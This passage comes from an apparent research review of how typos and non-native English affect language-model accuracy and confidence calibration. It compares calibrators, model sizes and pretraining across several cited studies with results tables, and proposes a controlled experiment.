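Raters judged that a human could have written about 95% of the altered sentences, and that 92% were at least somewhat likely to share the original's meaning. Still, Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their program produces the errors that hurt the model most, not the errors that learners really make. They planned to model learners' language directly. Later studies have come closer to doing so. Schmidtová and colleagues use documented spelling patterns, and FABLE uses graded fluency, but both test existing models rather than training one on learners' errors.

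### Calibrating separately for non-native writers

If robust training makes a model underconfident on text from non-native writers, a developer could fit one calibrator to that text and another to everyone else's. Work on calibration across languages offers a partial precedent. Earlier studies reviewed in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) found that models were generally less well calibrated outside English and that adding calibration examples in other languages partly reduced the errors.

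Separate calibrators for native and non-native writers help more when accuracy differs more between the two groups. In the food-review task, GPT-4o was right 77% of the time for native writers and 84% for non-native ones. A calibrator that gave every answer the same confidence, fitted on equal numbers of both, would report 80.5%, which is 3.5 points too high for native writers and 3.5 too low for non-native ones. Separate calibrators would remove both errors. On the objective tasks, where accuracies were 94% and 93%, the same calculation gives an error of only half a point. The group with higher accuracy also varies between tasks, so always lowering confidence on non-native text would make the food-review results worse.

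The main objection is that the system must work out who is a non-native writer, and a writer's first language, unlike the language of the text, is not visible. A fluent second-language writer may make fewer errors than a native speaker typing in a hurry, and many people would object to software guessing their background. The label can also do harm. When Reusens and colleagues told the five models whether the writer was a native speaker, all five became significantly more accurate for native speakers than for non-native ones on the objective tasks. With deliberately wrong labels, only two still did better for the native writers, so the label itself accounted for some of the difference. Claude's refusals to the man from the Russian village are another sign of this risk.

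One option is to give the label only to the calibrator and leave it out of the prompt. If the calibrator is added to a frozen model, the label can then change the confidence but not the answer. This prevents the effects that Reusens and colleagues measured, but the system still has to classify the user.

A developer could instead calibrate by features of the text, such as the number of misspelt words. A native speaker who types "mcuh" would then be treated the same as a learner who does. But the features must predict accuracy. Unusual phrasing hardly affected translation quality in the experiments by Schmidtová and colleagues, so a calibrator that lowered confidence because of it would disadvantage learners, even without identifying them as learners.

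The most convincing reply is to use group labels only in testing. Volunteers can state their first language, as the 124 participants did, and write the questions for a matched-pair test. If the test reveals unwarranted doubt, the developer can add more correctly answered learner text to the training mixture and test again. The finished system never classifies its users. A single calibrator may still leave a gap if the same signal, such as five agreeing answers, corresponds to different accuracy in different groups. The developer would then have to either accept the gap or ask users to volunteer their background.

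## Whether larger models and more pretraining shrink the cost

Switching to a larger model might help a developer whose calibrator is underconfident on clean text or on text from learners. There is good evidence that larger models lose less accuracy under noise. There is little evidence on whether they also lose less performance on clean text for the same gain in robustness. On noisy text, their raw confidence seems little better than that of smaller models.

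### Accuracy under typos

Within a model family, larger models usually lose less of their score to typos. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) reports that at a 10% typo rate, averaged over tasks and languages, Google's small Gemma models lost 9.9% of their clean score and the large ones lost 3.7%. The trend was also clear in the OLMo family. These losses are relative, so the difference in points can be smaller. If the small model scored 50% on clean text and the large one 80%, they would lose about 5 and 3 points.

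*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) tested each model only on questions it had answered correctly on clean text, with typos added to 1 to 16 tokens per question. Larger models kept more of their right answers but still lost some. Selecting questions this way probably overstates their advantage a little, because a small model's right answers include more lucky guesses, which any change to the text can undo.

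Comparisons between model families are less consistent. In *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025) found that the largest mT5 model (13 billion parameters) was the most robust of its family and the smallest (300 million) the least. But typos lowered the mT5 models' performance by only 2.27% on average, compared with 3.67% for Falcon and 4.27% for BLOOM, which they describe as larger. Larger models also gave better answers in the FABLE tests by Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, but that gain was averaged over all prompts, so it does not show that the penalty for weak English shrinks.

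*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* compares five decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. All five are versions of the same base model, Qwen3.5, with final training by Together AI (Tev1), Bespoke Labs (Nimble) or Cloudflare (Clef). The second column of the table shows how many predictions on sentence pairs changed when one in five content words contained a typo. The paper calls this 20% character noise, but the 20% refers to words. The other columns are for clean text. HANS consists of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on shared words, and the triage task sorts computer-generated notes on emergency patients into three levels of urgency.

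| Model | Flipped by typos | HANS accuracy | HANS ECE | Triage accuracy | Triage ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tev1, 0.8B | 17% | 66.3% | 0.213 | 63.7% | 0.151 |
| Tev1, 4B | 8.3% | 93.3% | 0.030 | 98.0% | 0.108 |
| Clef-Flash, 9B | 8.3% | 92.3% | 0.075 | 97.3% | 0.098 |
| Nimble, 9B | 5.0% | 89.3% | 0.087 | 99.7% | 0.090 |
| Clef, 27B | – | 94.0% | 0.032 | 100% | 0.091 |

Most of the improvement came between 0.8 and 4 billion parameters, and size explains little above that. On HANS, the 4B model had higher accuracy and a lower ECE than both 9B models. The two 9B models have the same size and base, so any real difference between them must come mainly from how the companies trained them. Their flip rates of 8.3% and 5.0% could also differ by chance, even if each figure is based on 300 sentence pairs.

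The audit concludes that, at every model size, miscalibration on clean HANS pairs exceeded the effect of typos and other surface noise. The figures support this for the 0.8B model, which had an ECE of 0.213 on HANS, while no kind of noise raised its ECE by more than 0.069. The claim is harder to check for the 4B model, because its HANS ECE was only 0.030 and the audit's tables give the effect of typos on ECE only for the smallest model.

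The flip rates also limit how underconfident robust training could make these models. A calibrator that cannot detect noise is underconfident on clean text by the noisy share of its training set times the accuracy lost to noise, and that loss cannot exceed the share of predictions that flip. If half the training text is noisy, the underconfidence is at most 8.5 points for the 0.8B model, about 4 points for the 4B model and Clef-Flash, and 2.5 points for Nimble. The 0.8B model's accuracy fell by 10 points, so its actual underconfidence would be 5 points. On this task, the underconfidence should be smaller for larger models.

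The same reasoning predicts much greater underconfidence on clean problems for a large model trained with harder noise. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025), a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters answered 94.1% of clean GSM8K problems correctly. Its accuracy fell to 48.2% at a typo strength of 30, on a scale where 0 is clean text, and to 29.5% at a strength of 50. If half the training text had typos at strength 30, a calibrator that cannot detect noise would give confidence 23 points too low on clean problems. The same calculation gave 13.3 points for DeepSeek-7B, which lost 26.6 points of accuracy in the DisCal experiments. The two studies add typos in different ways, so this doesn't show that the larger model is more fragile, but it does show that a large model with high clean accuracy can still lose much of it to typos.

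### Why high accuracy leaves more room for underconfidence

The triage results show that accurate models can be underconfident on clean text even without robust calibration training. The 27B model sorted all 150 of its notes correctly with an average confidence of about 91%, so its ECE of 0.091 must all be underconfidence. The 4B and 9B models got between 0.3% and 2.7% of their answers wrong. Overconfidence can add no more than a model's error rate to its ECE, so underconfidence must account for at least 0.07 of the ECE in both models. The 0.8B model was overconfident, with an average confidence of 78.3% and an accuracy of 63.7%.

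Fitting a temperature lowered the triage ECE of the four larger models to 0.015 or less, so this underconfidence is easy to remove with some labelled clean text. Without a matched control, researchers could still mistakenly attribute the underconfidence to the noisy examples.

Accuracy matters even more if a developer fits a calibrator on one model and reuses it on others. The formula for underconfidence assumes a separate fit for each model, so it counts only the accuracy lost to noise. A reused calibrator also reflects the accuracy of the model it was fitted on.

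The ceiling of 0.892 in DisCal's published gate leaves DeepSeek-7B underconfident by at least 0.6 percentage points on clean GSM8K problems. With the same gate, the 30B Qwen3 model, which gets 94.1% of them right, would be underconfident by at least 4.9 points. These figures are calculated, not measured, but they show that reusing a gate can cause more underconfidence as models improve.

Zhang and colleagues fitted the gate on DeepSeek-7B and reused it on the 14B version, so their results on noisy questions are a partial test. The table shows ECE with typos in 30% of the words.

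| Questions | 7B, no calibrator | 14B, no calibrator | 7B, DisCal | 14B, DisCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (easy) | 0.267 | 0.199 | 0.052 | 0.064 |
| GSM8K (medium) | 0.358 | 0.275 | 0.049 | 0.108 |
| AIME (hard) | 0.472 | 0.456 | 0.080 | 0.080 |

The 14B model was better calibrated than the 7B model before correction on all three sets, but after correction it was worse on two and level on the third. On GSM8K its remaining error was about twice that of the 7B model. One explanation is that the 14B model gets more questions right than the gate predicts, which would make it underconfident, but Zhang and colleagues don't report the direction of the error. GSM8K is also where the gate is most likely to work well with the 7B model, because it was fitted on that model's answers to GSM8K training problems. The result is a reason to refit the gate for each model.

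### Whether larger models know when noise has hurt them

Zhang and colleagues tested DeepSeek models of three sizes on noisy AIME problems, along with Qwen2.5-32B, an instruction-tuned model the same size as the largest DeepSeek model.

| Model | ECE, token confidence | AUROC, token confidence | ECE, DisCal | AUROC, DisCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.472 | 0.685 | 0.080 | 0.890 |
| DeepSeek-14B | 0.456 | 0.618 | 0.080 | 0.894 |
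| DeepSeek-32B | 0.423 | 0.671 | 0.066 | 0.902 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.771 | 0.666 | 0.063 | 0.863 |

The ECE of the DeepSeek models' token confidence fell by 0.049 between 7B and 32B, and better accuracy could explain the whole fall. When a model is nearly always certain, its ECE is roughly its average confidence minus its accuracy. If it stays just as certain but solves five more problems in every hundred, its ECE falls by about 0.05, even if it gets no better at recognising its mistakes. The AUROC figures fit this explanation, since they don't rise with size.

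The AUROC of the agreement rate between samples doesn't reliably improve with model size either. From the 7B to the 14B model, it rose from 0.744 to 0.806 on AIME, but it fell from 0.812 to 0.783 on GSM8K and barely changed on SVAMP.

The kind of model affected ECE far more than its size did. Qwen2.5-32B's ECE was 0.349 higher than DeepSeek-32B's, a gap seven times the improvement from DeepSeek-7B to DeepSeek-32B. The DeepSeek models were trained to imitate a reasoning model and Qwen2.5-32B was not, so it probably differs from them in accuracy on competition problems as well as in how certain it sounds. After DisCal, all four models had an ECE between 0.063 and 0.080. This is impressive for a method with three parameters fitted on the smallest model, but the models were so overconfident on hard, noisy problems that a gate which only lowers confidence was bound to help.

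A comparison of model sizes must also measure confidence the same way for each model. The audit of decision models tested Gemma4-8B, a conventional language model, in two ways. On HANS, its ECE was 0.144 when confidence came from the probability of its first output token and 0.378 when the model wrote out its probabilities in a structured reply. On ordinary sentence pairs, the first method gave 0.286 and the second 0.045. The choice of method changed ECE in the same model by more than most of the differences between model sizes described above.

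### Robust training at different sizes

The most systematic work on model size concerns deliberate attacks. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Pythia models of about 8 million to 12 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion on tasks such as spotting spam and labelling film reviews. They attacked the models by adding a short string of tokens to the end of each prompt. They counted an attack as successful only if the model had classified the text correctly without the added tokens, so that small models' ordinary mistakes did not make them look fragile.

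Size alone did not reliably make models harder to attack. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, though, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. When the task was to pick the longer of two words, size made no apparent difference.

Size mattered more once Howe and colleagues trained the models on attacked examples. They added 1,000 examples in each round of training and measured how often attacks still succeeded. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation overall because each example takes more computation to process. Larger models also often resisted kinds of attack they hadn't been trained on better than smaller ones did. If this carries over to benign noise, a large model trained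 on random typos might cope better with learners' errors. The attacks look nothing like learners' English, so this is only a possibility worth testing.

Needing fewer noisy examples to become robust could also lower a model's clean-data cost. Suppose a small model needs 2,000 noisy examples in a training set of 10,000, and a large one needs only 500 to become equally robust. The large model can then train on 95% clean text instead of 80%. But a model could become robust quickly and still lose accuracy on clean text, so measuring the cost requires comparing that accuracy before and after robust training at each model size. Spam classification would suit this comparison well because the smallest and largest Pythia models both classified at least 98% of clean emails correctly before any training on attacks. A 2-point loss at only one size would therefore be easy to interpret.

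The advantage of size is also unlikely to extend to a calibrator with only two or three parameters. DisCal's gate needs no more examples for a small model than for a large one, because fitting the gate doesn't train the model. The gate's clean-data cost depends on how the model behaves on clean and noisy questions, and on whether the developer refits the gate.

### More pretraining

The case for pretraining began with image models. Howe and colleagues cite several studies, including Hendrycks and others (2019), as finding that more unlabelled pretraining data makes image classifiers more robust to attacks. They also cite later image research that concluded scale alone would not solve the problem.

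The best evidence that extra data reduces the loss on clean inputs comes from Raghunathan and colleagues' experiments on small photographs, where adding 500,000 unlabelled images shrank the loss but did not remove it. Those images were part of the robust training itself, so the result only indirectly supports pretraining on clean data before robust training.

More pretraining should help language models because web text contains misspellings and second-language English. A model that has read more of it has probably seen "mcuh" many times in places where the meaning was clear. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues think the main likely reason mT5 handled typos best is that it had seen by far the most training tokens in all the languages they tested. But Falcon and BLOOM had also seen more data than the older BERT-like models and did worse. The researchers suggest that these two models' decoder-only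 design, which processes text from left to right, made some of the tasks harder.

Howe and colleagues similarly suspect that pretraining data helps explain why size made less difference to robustness in the Qwen2.5 models than in the Pythia models. Part of the reason is that the Qwen2.5 models covered a narrower range of sizes. But Qwen2.5 also trained on 18 trillion tokens, many of them written by larger models, while Pythia trained on about 300 billion. If pretraining did contribute, a small model with extensive pretraining may gain some of the robustness that usually comes with size. The two families also differ in their later training, so the comparison cannot settle the question.

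Later training, such as instruction tuning, can undo part of any benefit that pretraining brings to calibration. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, instruction tuning raised accuracy but also expected calibration error (ECE). Instruction-tuned models scored better overall in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, but the tuning did not seem to make them more robust to typos, especially at higher typo rates. A developer who picks a model for its extensive pretraining should therefore check the calibration of the finished version, which is the one people will use.

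### A controlled test of model size

DisCal comes closest to a controlled test, because the same gate ran on three sizes of one model family, but the results are all for noisy questions. A test of the clean-data cost would need few additions:

1. Take models that differ in size but share their training data and method as far as possible, such as the DeepSeek models at 7B, 14B and 32B.
2. For each size, fit one gate on clean problems and another on the same problems with typos.
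3. Apply both gates to clean test problems, and record average confidence, accuracy and the share of answers with at least 90% confidence.
4. Apply the gate fitted on the smallest model's noisy problems to the larger models as well.

The clean-data cost at each model size is the difference between the two gates' signed gaps. Both gates adjust the confidence of the same answers, so accuracy cancels out and the cost equals the difference in average confidence. Chance variation in which problems the model solves therefore has little effect on the measured cost, and a few hundred problems could be enough to detect a cost of one or two points.

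This test would still mix up size with accuracy, because larger models solve more of the problems. Researchers could repeat it with harder problems for the larger models, chosen so that every model has about the same accuracy on clean text. If the cost shrinks with size on GSM8K but not at equal accuracy, larger models have the advantage only because the questions are easier for them, and they would lose it once users asked harder ones.

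To test whether more pretraining shrinks the cost, researchers can compare copies of one model saved at several points during pretraining. Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version would instead show the effect of later training.

The arithmetic above suggests that where larger models lose less accuracy to typos, a gate refitted for each size should do less harm on clean data as the models grow. A gate reused from the smallest model should do more harm, because its ceiling stays at 0.892 while accuracy on clean questions rises.
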